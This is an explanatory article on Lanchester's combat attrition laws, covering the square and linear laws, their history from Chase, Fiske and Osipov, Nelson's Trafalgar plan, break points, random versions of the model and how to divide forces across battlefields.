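# Lanchester's laws: why ranged combat produces lopsided outcomes, and what terrain, logistics and ambush change

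## What Lanchester's equations describe

Lanchester's laws are equations that describe how two armed forces wear each other down. They are named after Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer and a pioneer of the car and the aeroplane. In *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916), he argued that when both sides fight with long-range weapons, the strength of a force grows with the square of its numbers. If he was right, a side that starts with a modest advantage can destroy its enemy and keep most of its own force. Many military simulations use equations derived from his. According to MacKay's *Lanchester combat models* (2005), teachers of tactics still value the simple version because it makes people think carefully about the conditions of a fight.

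Engineers now write attrition models for fights between autonomous machines. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) models an attacking swarm of armed drones fighting a defending swarm. Walton, Kaminer and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control*, study how many defenders a valuable target needs. People who think about conflict among AI systems are interested in the wider question of whether a small early lead tends to grow until one system dominates the rest, or to shrink until the systems are balanced.

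### Two numbers that fall together

Attrition is the wearing down of a force by losses over time. An attrition model tracks how many fighting units side A and side B have left. Both numbers fall as the fight goes on, each at a rate set by the opposing side.

The number of units A loses in a minute equals the number of units B still has multiplied by B's effectiveness, which is the number of A's units that one B unit puts out of action per minute. If B has 80 riflemen and each needs ten minutes, on average, to hit one man, their effectiveness is 0.1 per minute and A loses 8 men in the first minute. A's losses slow down as B's riflemen fall.

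A rule of this kind, which fixes how fast a quantity changes, is a rate equation. With α for the effectiveness of A's units and β for that of B's, the pair reads:

dA/dt = −βB

dB/dt = −αA

The left-hand side of the first line is the rate at which A changes, and the minus sign means that the change is a loss. Lanchester wrote the same pair of equations with b and r, for the "Blue" and "Red" forces.

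MacKay gives a version of the equations that doesn't require calculus. It subtracts each side's losses at the end of each period and starts the next period with the units that remain. Here is a fight between 100 units and 80, with an effectiveness of 0.1 per period on both sides.

| Periods elapsed | A | B | Force ratio (A ÷ B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 92 | 70 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 85 | 61 | 1.40 |
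| 3 | 79 | 52 | 1.51 |
| 5 | 69 | 37 | 1.87 |
| 10 | 57 | 5 | 10.5 |

B's last units fall in the eleventh period, when A still has 57. As the periods are made shorter, that figure approaches 60. The last column shows the force ratio, which is A's numbers divided by B's. It starts at 1.25 and climbs faster and faster, because each loss B takes also reduces its fire on A.

The exchange ratio compares losses instead of numbers. After five periods B has lost 43 units and A 31, an exchange ratio of about 1.4 in A's favour. Lanchester used the two ratios together to determine when unlike forces are evenly matched. In his example, 500 men with magazine rifles face 1,000 men with slower single-loading rifles. After a while the 500 have lost 100 and the 1,000 have lost 200. The force ratio is still 2, at 800 against 400, so neither side is gaining. To keep the ratio constant, each magazine rifle has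 to be four times as effective as a single-loading rifle, because half as many men are doing twice the damage.

A unit can be a soldier, a platoon, a tank, a warship or an aircraft, and MacKay shows that the choice of unit doesn't change who wins. If an analyst counts A's army in platoons of 30, its numbers shrink thirtyfold, but each unit is 30 times as effective and takes 30 times as long to destroy, so the fight runs exactly as before. Real platoons may fight better than 30 separate men, for instance by guarding each other's backs, and the calculation then needs new values. MacKay warns against the common shortcut of adding 1,000 soldiers to 20 tanks "worth" 30 soldiers each and entering 1,600 units in the equations. This converts effectiveness into numbers, when the point of the model is to treat them separately.

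### The sword and the rifle

Lanchester began his argument by contrasting ancient and modern weapons. A swordsman can parry a blow or take it on his shield, and as long as the line holds he faces roughly one opponent at a time, however many men the enemy has massed behind. A rifleman cannot parry a bullet, so his defence is to shoot the enemy first, and ten enemies can aim at him as easily as one.

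He then illustrated the difference with numbers. A Blue army of 1,000 catches a Red army of 1,000 divided into two halves and attacks one before the other. With swords and equal skill, Blue loses about 500 men destroying the first half, so the second fight starts even. With rifles, Blue loses only about 134 men and meets the remaining 500 with 866. Massing men against part of an enemy army is therefore nearly decisive with rifles, though it gives almost no advantage with swords.

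Lanchester deliberately presented the two cases as extremes. He acknowledged that bows and crossbows had already let many men attack a few, and that a fleeing army in any age suffered from its pursuers' numbers. Fowler (1995), in *De Physica Belli*, a physicist's review of the theory written at the US Army Missile Command, adds that the Greek phalanx and the Roman legion owed part of their success to packing more men into the line of contact. Sword combat therefore fits the idealized case less neatly than it first appears to, but it still differs in kind from ranged combat.

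The rifle case depends on aimed fire. Each man shoots at a particular enemy, and when that enemy falls he turns to another. Lanchester had in mind the sniping of the Boer War. Unaimed fire goes into an area where the enemy is, or probably is, so its results depend on how densely the enemy occupies the ground. In one of Lanchester's own calculations, an aeroplane flies low along a strip of ground and fires its machine gun at infantry lying there with about 100 square feet to each man. A man lying flat covers about 5 square feet, so one bullet in twenty hits a man. With half as many men on the same strip, only one bullet in forty would. Aimed fire is just as effective against thinly spread targets, provided the rifleman can still find one.

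The equations for unaimed fire therefore contain both numbers on each line. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) sets the two systems side by side, and in the notation used above the second one is:

dA/dt = −βAB

dB/dt = −αAB

The letter β now stands for the share of A's remaining force that one B unit hits in a minute. The extra factor removes the advantage of concentrating forces, and Lanchester remarked that shelling an area brings modern armies back towards the conditions of ancient war.

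### Where the equations came from

Jehu Valentine Chase had the idea before Lanchester. In 1902, as a lieutenant in the US Navy, he wrote a short paper at the Naval War College on the effect of superior force in sea fights. He gave every ship a stock of "life" and a rate at which it could destroy the life of enemy ships, and he spread the damage evenly over each fleet. This led him to equations of the same type as Lanchester's for aimed fire. The navy classified the paper and did not release it until 1972, so it influenced hardly anyone.

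Another American officer, Commander Bradley Fiske, reached the same result by arithmetic. His essay "American Naval Policy" won the US Naval Institute's prize for 1905. In a later book that expanded the essay, he described a battle as a series of periods. By Fowler's account, each fleet's loss in a period was a fixed fraction of the opposing fleet's strength at the start of that period. Fiske set the fraction at 0.1, the value in the table above, and used it for both fleets because the warships of his day carried similar guns. *Letter to the Editor—The Fiske Model of Warfare*, published in *Operations Research* in 1962, credits him with anticipating Lanchester's book by at least ten years.

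In the printed discussion of *American Naval Policy*, Wilson and other officers mostly praised Fiske's essay, and Lieutenant-Commander A. P. Niblack found its tables "admirable, original, and valuable". But Niblack rejected Fiske's general principle that a navy has to be stronger than its enemy when a war starts. He replied that it need only be stronger at the end, and that strategy and tactics bring this about. His reply contains the main objection to predicting an outcome from the starting numbers alone, which is that a clever commander can choose which parts of the two forces meet.

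Lanchester published his version as a series of articles in the journal *Engineering* between September and December 1914. The equations appeared in the 2 October article, and the book followed in 1916. He was writing about the military use of aircraft and treated the mathematics as a digression. He expected the law to suit air fighting particularly well, because an air gunner aims at one machine at a time and because attackers can come from above and below as well as from every side.

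Meanwhile, a Russian named M. Osipov had worked out much the same theory. He published it in five parts in the journal *Voenniy Sbornik* (Military Collection) between June and October 1915. Robert Helmbold and Allan Rehm translated it into English as *The Influence of the Numerical Strength of Engaged Forces in Their Casualties* (Osipov 1995). They believe he worked independently, because he claimed priority and cited no earlier work, and because they think so original a study needed long preparation. The Dupuy Institute (2017), a research group that studies the history of combat, also thinks he probably did not know of Lanchester. Nobody has found out who Osipov was. He denied having any practical military experience, yet he quoted field regulations with ease.

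Osipov went further than Lanchester in some ways. He gave explicit formulas for the numbers left at any moment, included artillery and machine guns (he estimated that one cannon was worth about 100 infantrymen), and tested his theory against 38 battles fought between 1805 and 1905. He also knew that armies seldom fight to the last man. The share of losses at which a side gives up is its break point, which Osipov put at roughly 20 per cent from his battles. In the fight of 100 against 80, a break point of 20 per cent would end the fight during the second period, when B is down to 64 and A to about 87. A would have lost 13 units and B 16. If the same fight continued to the end, A would lose 43 units and B all 80. An early break point can therefore make a fight look fairly even when it would have become very lopsided had it continued. Helmbold and Rehm call a fixed percentage of this kind inadmissible,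 though it is still common.

### What has to be true for the equations to hold

The aimed-fire equations rest on five conditions, and few real fights meet all of them.

- Every unit on both sides is within range of the enemy and fires from the first minute. Lanchester took care to say that his law holds "in the open", and he exempted a small force that has hidden or dug itself in.
- Fire moves at once to a new target. Nobody wastes shots on a man who has already fallen or spends time looking for the next one. MacKay describes the result as a constant bloody mêlée, with both forces thoroughly mixed.
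- Nothing arrives from outside. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) describes the classical model as one of two isolated armies without reinforcements.
- Neither side retreats or surrenders. The equations contain no break point, and an analyst who wants one has to add it. Fowler regrets that Lanchester made total destruction the measure of victory, a habit that later writers kept.
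- Effectiveness stays constant. The hundredth minute is as deadly, man for man, as the first, with no fatigue or shortage of ammunition and no change in the range.

The equations account for leadership, training and morale only as far as these can be folded into α and β. Lanchester expected readers to object that with so much left out it was "ridiculous to pretend to calculate anything". He answered that general staffs and newspapers already counted men and ships before every war, and that counting is mathematics too. He wrote that trusting a bare count while refusing any further calculation is like trusting a weighing machine while refusing to allow for the known inequality of its arms. This is a fair reply to someone who compares forces by counting heads, but only the record of actual battles can show whether the further calculation is right.

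The equations also leave out chance. They describe averages, and Lanchester noted that they do not hold strictly when numbers are small, since a lucky shot matters a great deal when three men face two. Chance also matters in large forces if they are closely matched. Under the equations, two armies of equal size and effectiveness would shrink together without either ever winning. Lanchester pointed out that this equality is unstable, because any advantage either side gains, by luck or otherwise, tends to grow.

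## Aimed fire and the square law

The square law follows from the two aimed-fire equations in a few lines of algebra:

dA/dt = −βB

dB/dt = −αA

Multiply the first equation by αA and the second by βB. Both right-hand sides become −αβAB, so the left-hand sides are equal as well:

αA · dA/dt = βB · dB/dt

The product A · dA/dt is half the rate at which A² changes, and the same holds for B. So αA² and βB² fall at the same rate throughout the fight, and the difference between them stays what it was at the start:

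αA² − βB² = αA0² − βB0²

Lanchester defined the fighting strength of a force as its effectiveness times the square of its numbers, so side A has strength αA² and side B has strength βB².

The constant difference settles who wins. If A starts with more strength, the difference is positive and has to stay positive. A cannot reach zero while B still has units, because the difference would then be negative. B therefore runs out first, and setting B to zero gives the number of units that A has left:

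survivors = √(A0² − (β/α) × B0²)

In the fight of 100 against 80 with equal effectiveness, the larger side ends with √(10,000 − 6,400), or 60, survivors. The formula uses only the ratio of the two sides' effectiveness, so doubling both makes the fight go twice as fast but leaves the number of survivors unchanged.

Lanchester also proved the law with a drawing. He drew a square for each force, with sides proportional to the force's size, and showed that both squares lose the same area in any short interval of the fight. At equal effectiveness, the survivor formula is then Pythagoras's theorem. The winner's starting force is the longest side of a right-angled triangle, and the loser's starting force and the survivors are the two shorter sides. The fight of 100 against 80 gives sides of 100, 80 and 60.

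### How the gap widens

*Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat* shows where the square comes from by dividing each side's losses in the equations by its own numbers, which gives each man's risk. That risk is the enemy's effectiveness times the number of enemies per man. When 1,000 riflemen fight 500, each of the 500 faces the fire of two enemies and each of the 1,000 faces the fire of half an enemy, so a man on the smaller side runs four times the risk. The numerical advantage is squared because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more men.

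If both sides are equally effective, subtracting one equation from the other shows that the gap A − B grows exponentially, at a rate equal to the effectiveness. If each man hits an enemy every ten minutes on average, the gap doubles about every seven minutes for as long as the fight lasts. A force of 1,000 that meets 900 starts 100 men ahead and ends 436 ahead, although it has lost more than half its men. Atkinson, Kress and MacKay (2021), in *Targeting, Deployment and Loss-Tolerance in Lanchester Engagements*, call this "ganging up" by the winning side. Lanchester called equality unstable for the same reason.

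The table shows how many men a force of 1,000 loses when it destroys smaller forces whose men are equally effective. The durations assume that each man scores one hit every ten minutes.

| Smaller force | Losses of the 1,000 | Survivors | Exchange ratio | Duration in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 564 | 436 | 1.6 | 14.7 |
| 800 | 400 | 600 | 2.0 | 11.0 |
| 500 | 134 | 866 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| 333 | 57 | 943 | 5.8 | 3.5 |

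Against an enemy 10 per cent smaller, the winner loses more than half its force. At two to one it loses about one man in seven, and at three to one about one in eighteen. A commander who can choose how many men to send should therefore send more than he needs to win. If he sends 1,000 against 800, 600 come back. If he sends 1,200, 894 come back, so the extra 200 men raise the number of survivors by 294.

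The lower rows are the most doubtful. *Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat* collects criticisms by Joshua Epstein, an American modeller, who objects that the equations contain no diminishing returns. At any moment the exchange ratio rises in proportion to the force ratio, however large that ratio is, and crowding never stops the larger side from using all its weapons. Three men can easily shoot at one, but thirty would probably get in each other's way.

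### Fights that stop early

Adding a break point requires no new mathematics, because αA² − βB² stays constant until the fight stops. Suppose the 500 in the third row of the table give up after losing 100 men. Their strength falls by 500² − 400², or 90,000. The 1,000 lose the same amount of strength, which leaves them with √910,000, or about 954 men, a loss of 46.

The exchange ratio in the shortened fight is 2.2, compared with 3.7 in a fight to the finish. The winner takes most of its losses early, while many enemy soldiers are still firing. It loses 46 men destroying the first 100 of the enemy's 500, but only 6 destroying the last 100. By withdrawing in time, the weaker side avoids the later part of the fight, when it would lose many men and inflict few losses.

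If both sides have the same break point, the square law still picks the same winner. Unequal break points can reverse the result. Atkinson and colleagues derive the condition under which both sides reach their limits together. Write a for the share of its force that A still has when it gives up, and b for the same share on side B. The sides are then evenly matched when

αA0² × (1 − a²) = βB0² × (1 − b²)

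Suppose 1,000 men who give up after losing 20 per cent fight 800 who will continue until they have lost half. With equal effectiveness, the left-hand side is 360,000 and the right-hand side is 480,000, so the smaller force wins. It does so despite losing more men, having lost 271 by the time the larger force has lost 200 and leaves.

In the example, a difference in willingness to take losses outweighs a 25 per cent advantage in men, so a prediction based only on numbers can be wrong. A break point is also much harder to know beforehand than the number of rifles.

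### Beating an enemy in parts

Lanchester derived the law to explain why generals try to mass their forces. In his main example, a Blue army of 1,000 men fights a Red army of equal size, weapons and skill, but meets it one half at a time, which soldiers call defeat in detail. Blue has 866 men left after the first fight. The survivor formula gives √(866² − 500²), or 707 men, after the second, so Blue destroys the whole Red army and loses 293 men.

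Splitting a force weakens it because fighting strength depends on the square of its numbers. Two groups of 500 men fighting one after the other have a combined strength of 500² + 500² = 500,000, half that of 1,000 men fighting together. Lanchester illustrated this with armies of 50,000, 40,000 and 30,000. The 50,000 can fight the 40,000 and then the 30,000 on even terms, because 50² = 40² + 30². If the two smaller armies combine first, their strength is nearly double that of the 50,000. By the survivor formula, they would destroy the larger army and still have about 49,000 of their 70,000 men.

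Dividing a force further makes it weaker still. Ten detachments of 100 men that arrive one after another are as strong as a single force of 316, and a thousand men who arrive one at a time are as strong as a force of 32. Lanchester admitted that this last case might seem to refute his law, but he thought the result correct for open ground, where a handful of men who attack a large army die before they can do noticeable damage.

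A smaller army can also offset its disadvantage by concentrating against one part of the enemy at a time. Lanchester imagined 1,400 Blue soldiers against 1,000 Red. In a single battle, Blue wins with a little over 400 losses. If Red fights the Blue army in two separate groups of 700, it destroys the first for a loss of about 300 and meets the second with about equal numbers. Lanchester cited as historical examples Napoleon's defeat of two Austrian armies near Verona before they could unite, and Archduke Charles's campaign against the French generals Jourdan and Moreau in 1796.

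Lanchester drew a lesson for the Royal Navy of 1914. A country that splits its battle fleet into two equal squadrons, too far apart to help each other, needs about 40 per cent more ships to be as safe as before, since the two squadrons match the single fleet only if each has 1/√2 (about 71 per cent) as many ships. He added that even this figure is too low, because an enemy that has beaten one squadron may go home for repairs before it faces the other, and the crews of the squadron that fights first will know their task is hopeless.

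#### Nelson's plan in numbers

Lanchester's most detailed example is the memorandum Admiral Nelson wrote on 9 October 1805, shortly before the Battle of Trafalgar. Nelson expected to have 40 ships against a combined French and Spanish fleet of 46. Fleets of the time customarily sailed in parallel lines and fought ship against ship. Under the square law, their strengths in such a battle would have been 1,600 and 2,116, and the British fleet would have lost all its ships and left 23 enemy ships afloat.

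Nelson planned to cut the enemy line near the middle, sending 32 of his ships against the 23 in the rear half and using the other eight to hold up the 23 in front. Sailing ships were slow to turn around, sometimes taking hours in light winds, so the front half could not quickly come to the rescue. In the main action Nelson would have had 1,024 units of strength against 529, almost two to one. By the survivor formula he would have finished it with about 22 ships, enough to face the remaining 23 after the eight had damaged some of them. Adding up both actions, Lanchester put the British at 32² + 8² = 1,088 and their enemies at 23² + 23² = 1,058, which turned a British deficit of 516 into a surplus of 30.

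Cutting a line into equal halves reduces its total strength more than any other single cut. Lanchester was so struck by the match with Nelson's plan that he suspected Nelson of having some equivalent rule for his tactics. The calculation is good evidence that the plan was sound, but the battle is much weaker evidence for the law. Only 27 British ships met 33 enemy ships, they attacked in two columns instead of the planned three, and Lanchester himself credited the British with better seamanship and gunnery. A fleet that shoots better can win even with a poor plan, so the victory doesn't show how much the concentration contributed.

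All of these cases depend on one side being able to choose where and when to fight. Niblack made this point in reply to Fiske in 1905. Under the square law, a commander who can always meet half of the enemy at a time needs only 71 per cent of the enemy's numbers.

### Quality against quantity

Two forces are equal under the square law when αA0² = βB0². This is why Lanchester's 500 magazine rifles had to be four times as effective as the 1,000 single-loading rifles they faced. Against three times their number, they would have to be nine times as effective.

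Lanchester explained the reason with machine guns. Suppose one machine-gunner does as much damage in a given time as 16 riflemen. Under the square law, it takes 250 gunners to replace a battalion of 1,000 riflemen, not the 63 or so you get by dividing 1,000 by 16. When 250 gunners face 1,000 riflemen, four riflemen aim at each gunner, so he lasts a quarter as long as he would against one. He does 16 times a rifleman's damage for a quarter of the time, which makes him equal to four riflemen, and 250 gunners equal to 1,000.

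The handicap exists only because the riflemen can pick out the gunners and aim at them. If they have to fire into an area instead, a gunner's value rises back towards that of 16 men.

The same reasoning gives a rough value for mixed forces. Lanchester's rule is to take the square root of each unit's fighting value, add the roots together and square the total. If a machine-gunner is worth 16 riflemen, a force of 600 riflemen and 100 machine-gunners counts as 600 + 400, or 1,000 riflemen. The rule is a compromise, because the true figure depends on whom the enemy shoots first. If gunners and riflemen are equally easy to hit, the aimed-fire equations give a value of 800 riflemen when the enemy picks off the gunners first, and about 1,240 when it spreads its fire evenly over everyone. A few very effective units are therefore more valuable when the enemy cannot tell them from the rest.

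The square law does not always favour cheap, numerous weapons. The comparison between quality and numbers assumes that a better unit is no harder to destroy. But armour, speed or longer range lowers the enemy's effectiveness, and a side that doubles its own effectiveness while halving the enemy's gains as much as one that doubles its numbers. A unit that is four times as effective is also the better purchase if it costs less than twice as much.

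### Splitting a force over several battlefields

Lanchester's examples mostly show what to do about an enemy who has already divided his army, while Slavík and Švígler (2026), in *Optimal Allocation in Combat Models with Multiple Battlefields*, study a commander who has to divide his own. The commander knows the enemy's numbers on each battlefield, which are fixed. He distributes his units before the fighting starts and cannot move them afterwards. Each battlefield has a threshold, the smallest force that will destroy the enemy there. Under the square law, the threshold is the enemy's number multiplied by √(β/α), where α is the effectiveness of the commander's units and β that of the enemy's.

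The best division depends on what the commander wants. If he wants to destroy as many enemy units as possible, Slavík and Švígler prove that there is always a best plan in which every battlefield receives either nothing or exactly its threshold, with at most one exception that gets whatever is left over. Sending only part of the threshold is wasteful because damage rises faster than numbers. Against 100 equally effective enemies, 50 men destroy about 13 before they die, while 100 men destroy all 100.

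Trying to kill as many enemies as possible can mean winning no battles. Suppose 95 men face 100 enemies in one place and 30 in another, all equally effective. If 30 men go to the smaller battle and 65 to the larger, they wipe out the smaller enemy force and destroy 54 enemies in all. If all 95 go to the larger battle, they all die but destroy about 69.

Other goals lead to different rules:

- To win on as many battlefields as possible, the commander fills the lowest threshold first, then the next lowest, until his units run out.
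- To bring back as many of his own units as possible, when all of them have to fight, he sends everyone to the battlefield with the lowest threshold.
- To get the best exchange ratio, he also sends everyone to one battlefield, the one where the whole force would achieve the highest ratio.
- To destroy the enemy everywhere at the lowest cost, he divides his force in proportion to the thresholds.

Only the last rule favours spreading out. If 800 men face groups of 300 and 100, it assigns 600 to the first and 200 to the second, and about 693 survive. An even split also wins both battles, but only about 652 survive.

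Slavík and Švígler also show that the problem of destroying the most enemies is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. The difficulty lies in choosing which battlefields to fill, as in packing a bag with items of awkward sizes. In practice this is a mild obstacle. When the numbers are whole, their exact method takes a number of steps that grows with the size of the force and the square of the number of battlefields. For 10,000 units and 20 battlefields, that is a few million steps, which is trivial for a computer.

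A more serious limit is that units cannot move once fighting has begun. Under that rule, 1,000 men who have to destroy two groups of 500 can do no better than send 500 against each, and both battles end in mutual destruction. Lanchester's Blue army, facing the same two groups, beats one, then marches to the other and finishes with 707 men. Most of the benefit of concentration in his examples comes from moving the army between battles.

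### The part that luck plays

In a random version of the model, units fall one at a time, and chance decides which side loses the next one. Kearney and Martin (2019), in *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat*, set the probability that B loses the next unit at αA/(αA + βB), which is A's share of the total fire. If A has 12 units, B has 10 and all are equally effective, B loses the first unit with probability 12/22 (55 per cent). They solved this version exactly and found that A wins 77 per cent of the time. Under Lanchester's equations, A would win every time, with six or seven survivors.

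For larger forces they give an approximation that is easy to calculate. At equal effectiveness it depends on one number:

θ = ½(A0² − B0²) ÷ √((A0³ + B0³)/3)

The numerator is half of A's lead in fighting strength, and the denominator measures how far luck typically shifts that lead. A's chance of winning is the share of a normal curve that lies below θ, measured in standard deviations from the mean. If both forces are ten times as large, the numerator grows a hundredfold but the denominator only about thirtyfold, so luck matters less. The table applies the formula to a side that is always 10 per cent smaller than its enemy.

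| Forces | θ for the larger side | Chance that the smaller side wins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 against 9 | 0.40 | 35% |
| 100 against 90 | 1.25 | 10.5% |
| 1,000 against 900 | 3.96 | 0.004% |

A 10 per cent advantage therefore helps little in a skirmish but almost guarantees victory in a battle between thousands. By the same formula, a force of 100 needs about 13 more men than its enemy to win 95 per cent of the time, while a force of 10,000 needs only about 134 more, a lead of little more than 1 per cent. The same instability that makes small fights hard to predict allows such a small lead to decide a large one.

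A likely winner may still fall behind for a time. The weaker side can win only if the two forces first become evenly matched, after which each has about an even chance. Kearney and Martin infer that the forces become evenly matched about twice as often as the weaker side wins. In the fight of 100 against 90, the larger force therefore has roughly a one in five chance of losing its lead at some stage.

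When the forces are closely matched, the number of survivors is harder to predict than the winner. In *The OK Corral and the Power of the Law*, Williams and McIlroy (1998) calculated the average number of survivors for pairs of forces totalling 16,384. They named the model after the 1881 gunfight in Tombstone, Arizona, and assumed that everyone was a very poor shot.

| Forces | Survivors by Lanchester's equations | Average survivors in the random version |
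|---|---|---|
| 8,192 against 8,192 | 0 | 904 |
| 8,200 against 8,184 | 512 | 915 |
| 8,224 against 8,160 | 1,024 | 1,059 |
| 8,320 against 8,064 | 2,048 | 2,024 |
| 8,704 against 7,680 | 4,096 | 4,093 |

In the random version, two equal armies never wipe each other out, because one of them sooner or later gets a lucky lead, which then grows. The average number of survivors rises with the 3/4 power of the starting numbers, so the winner keeps about a third of its force when each side starts with 100 and about a tenth when each starts with 10,000. Once one side has a lead of a few per cent, the random version and the equations give nearly the same averages.

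Brian McCue, an American military analyst who had written about the problem in *Instability and Granularity in Lanchester Battles* (2016), goes further. According to the summary of his later book in The Dupuy Institute's *Beyond Lanchester* (2021), he argues that the square law's instability makes its predicted end state one of the least likely outcomes. He is right about equal forces, where the law predicts that nobody survives, because in Kearney and Martin's formula the probability of a given number of survivors shrinks towards zero as that number does. But the claim fails for clearly unequal forces, at least in this version of the model. When 1,000 men fight 500, the same formula gives about 866 survivors, give or take 22.

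The luck discussed so far is only the chance of which unit falls next. It averages out in large forces because thousands of separate shots rarely all go the same way. *The Stochastic Properties of Large Battle Models* states that repeated runs of a large model give similar casualties when the fate of each weapon strongly affects only a few others. This condition fails when a bomb sinks an aircraft carrier with all its aircraft, or when an order sends a whole division the wrong way.

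*The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* adds broader disturbances to the square law, such as weather, mistaken orders and faulty intelligence. It assumes that these disturbances grow in proportion to the forces, so having ten times as many men on both sides leaves the result just as uncertain. An attacker's chance of winning at a given force ratio then depends on relative effectiveness and on how many losses each side will accept. Nobody can choose between the two versions by mathematics alone, because that depends on whether bad luck in war affects individual soldiers independently or whole armies at once. The historical record gives some support to the second view, because force ratios were a poor guide to who won in Janice Fain's study of 60 engagements in Italy in 1943 and 1944, reprinted in The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester Equations*.

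## The linear law and the cases in between

In fights that follow the linear law, a side's strength is its effectiveness times its numbers, αA for one side and βB for the other. A force of 1,000 that destroys 500 equally effective enemies has 500 men left, instead of the 866 it would keep under the square law. Two quite different kinds of fight lead to this law, duels along a line and fire into an area, and *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* calls these cases the first and second linear laws.

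### Duels in a line

When 1,000 swordsmen meet 500 along an unbroken line, they fight 500 duels. The other 500 men wait behind and step forward as their comrades fall. The number of duels at any moment is the size of the smaller force, written min(A, B), so the equations are:

dA/dt = −β × min(A, B)

dB/dt = −α × min(A, B)

Multiply the first equation by α and the second by β, and the right-hand sides become equal. So αA and βB fall at the same rate, and the difference between them never changes:

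αA − βB = αA0 − βB0

If A wins, setting B to zero gives its survivors:

survivors = A0 − (β/α) × B0

MacKay points out that any model gives a linear law if the ratio between the two sides' losses doesn't depend on their numbers. The duels can speed up, slow down or pause without changing the result. Lanchester admitted one small exception towards the end of the fight, when the last few men on the losing side have to fight more than their own number.

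### Fire into an area

When two forces shell each other's positions, each shell hits more men where more are lying, so the equations for unaimed fire contain both numbers:

dA/dt = −βAB

dB/dt = −αAB

Multiplying by α and β as before makes both right-hand sides −αβAB, so αA − βB is constant here too. When 1,000 men fight 500 in this way, the larger force fires twice as many shells, but each of its shells lands among half as many men. If the two sides are equally effective, they lose men at the same rate.

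Unaimed fire follows the linear law only if the target area stays the same whatever the numbers, as Lanchester assumed. If a force of twice the size takes up twice the ground, and its survivors close up as men fall, each shell hits the same number of men. The square law then applies, even though nobody is aiming. By MacKay's formula, a force that spreads over twice the area without growing halves the enemy's effectiveness, which under the linear law helps as much as doubling its own numbers.

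One-on-one fighting and unaimed fire have the same outcome but a different pace. Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2016), in *Dispersed combat as mass action with finite search*, note that the equations for unaimed fire do not quite describe one-on-one fighting, a mismatch revealed by experiments on duelling ants. If 1,000 swordsmen are fighting 500 and another 1,000 join the larger army, the number of duels stays at 500, but the product of the two armies' sizes, which sets the rate of losses in those equations, doubles. Fire into an area also hits less often as the targets thin out. When two equal forces fire at each other this way, each halving of their numbers takes twice as long as the one before, whereas duellists need the same time for every halving.

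### What a larger force gains and loses

The table compares the two laws for a force of 1,000. The last two columns show how many times more effective the smaller force must be to make the fight even.

| Smaller force | Survivors of the 1,000, square law | Survivors of the 1,000, linear law | Effectiveness needed, square law | Effectiveness needed, linear law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 436 | 100 | 1.23 | 1.11 |
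| 800 | 600 | 200 | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| 500 | 866 | 500 | 4 | 2 |
| 333 | 943 | 667 | 9 | 3 |

Under the linear law, the larger force still wins if its men are as good as the enemy's, but it loses one man for each enemy it kills. Its lead in men therefore stays the same throughout the fight instead of growing. Its force ratio still grows, because a lead of 500 men is a ratio of 2 to 1 when the enemy has 500 men left and 6 to 1 when he has 100.

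Under the linear law, dividing a force doesn't weaken it, so concentrating it has no advantage. A commander with 800 men who has to destroy groups of 300 and 100 can divide his men in any way that wins both battles. Slavík and Švígler show that the number of survivors is always the same, in this case 400. If he cares only about the exchange ratio, he should fight wherever his men have the greatest advantage in effectiveness, and the number he sends makes no difference.

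### Machine-gunners and riflemen

Between the values in the table's last two columns, the two laws predict different winners. A force that is outnumbered three to one but five times as effective wins under the linear law and loses under the square law. Lanchester drew what he called an unexpected deduction from a case of this kind, in which 100 men with machine guns, each doing as much damage as 16 riflemen, face 1,200 men with ordinary rifles.

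At long range, both sides fire at a stretch of front instead of at individual men. The riflemen lose 16 men for every gunner they hit, so they need 1,600 men to match the 100 gunners and have only 1,200. If they stay where they are, they all die and 25 gunners survive.

If the riflemen advance until every man can pick a target, the square law applies. Lanchester supposed that they lose half their number on the way. The remaining 600 have a strength of 600², or 360,000, against 16 × 100², or 160,000, for the gunners, and win with about 447 men left. Since 400 riflemen would be enough for an even fight, the attackers can lose up to two thirds of their force while closing in. Lanchester concluded that very deadly weapons can make it essential to get close to the enemy, almost regardless of losses.

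The arithmetic is right, but Lanchester assumed the figure of one half. Men who cross open ground become individual targets before they can see the gunners well enough to aim back. During that part of the fight, only the gunners have the benefit of aimed fire, and the attack fails if the riflemen lose more than 800 men.

A larger force should generally look for a fight in which it can aim. If it can win, it has at least as many survivors under the square law as under the linear law, provided that relative effectiveness is the same in both. A smaller force usually wants the reverse. MacKay suggests that it spread out and hide its tanks, for instance just inside the edge of a wood, so that the enemy has to fire blindly. He warns that if the enemy later manages to aim, it can easily defeat the scattered tanks in parts, so they have to be able to regroup quickly.

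A small force that is only slightly outnumbered and much more effective is an exception. If 100 men are 16 times as effective as their 150 enemies, about 93 survive under the square law and 91 under the linear law. Aimed fire suits them slightly better because it ends the fight before the enemy can do much damage. Once a force is outnumbered by more than two to one, no advantage in effectiveness makes the square law better for it.

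### An exponent for each side

Both laws are special cases of a more general pair of equations, which MacKay takes from Bracken's study of the Ardennes campaign:

dA/dt = −β × B^p × A^q

dB/dt = −α × A^p × B^q

The power p measures how strongly a side's numbers add to the losses it inflicts, and q how strongly they add to the losses it suffers. To find the constant, multiply the first equation by αA^(p−q) and the second by βB^(p−q). The right-hand sides are equal again, and the quantity that stays constant is

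αA^n − βB^n, where n = 1 + p − q

The exponent n is the power to which numbers are raised in fighting strength.

| Kind of fight | p | q | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed fire | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Unaimed fire into a fixed area | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Duels on a front of fixed width | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Losses that depend only on a side's own numbers | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The fights in the second and third rows follow the same law for different reasons. Under unaimed fire, an extra man helps his side by shooting but harms it equally by being one more target. On a front of fixed width, he stands in reserve, so he neither helps nor harms his side.

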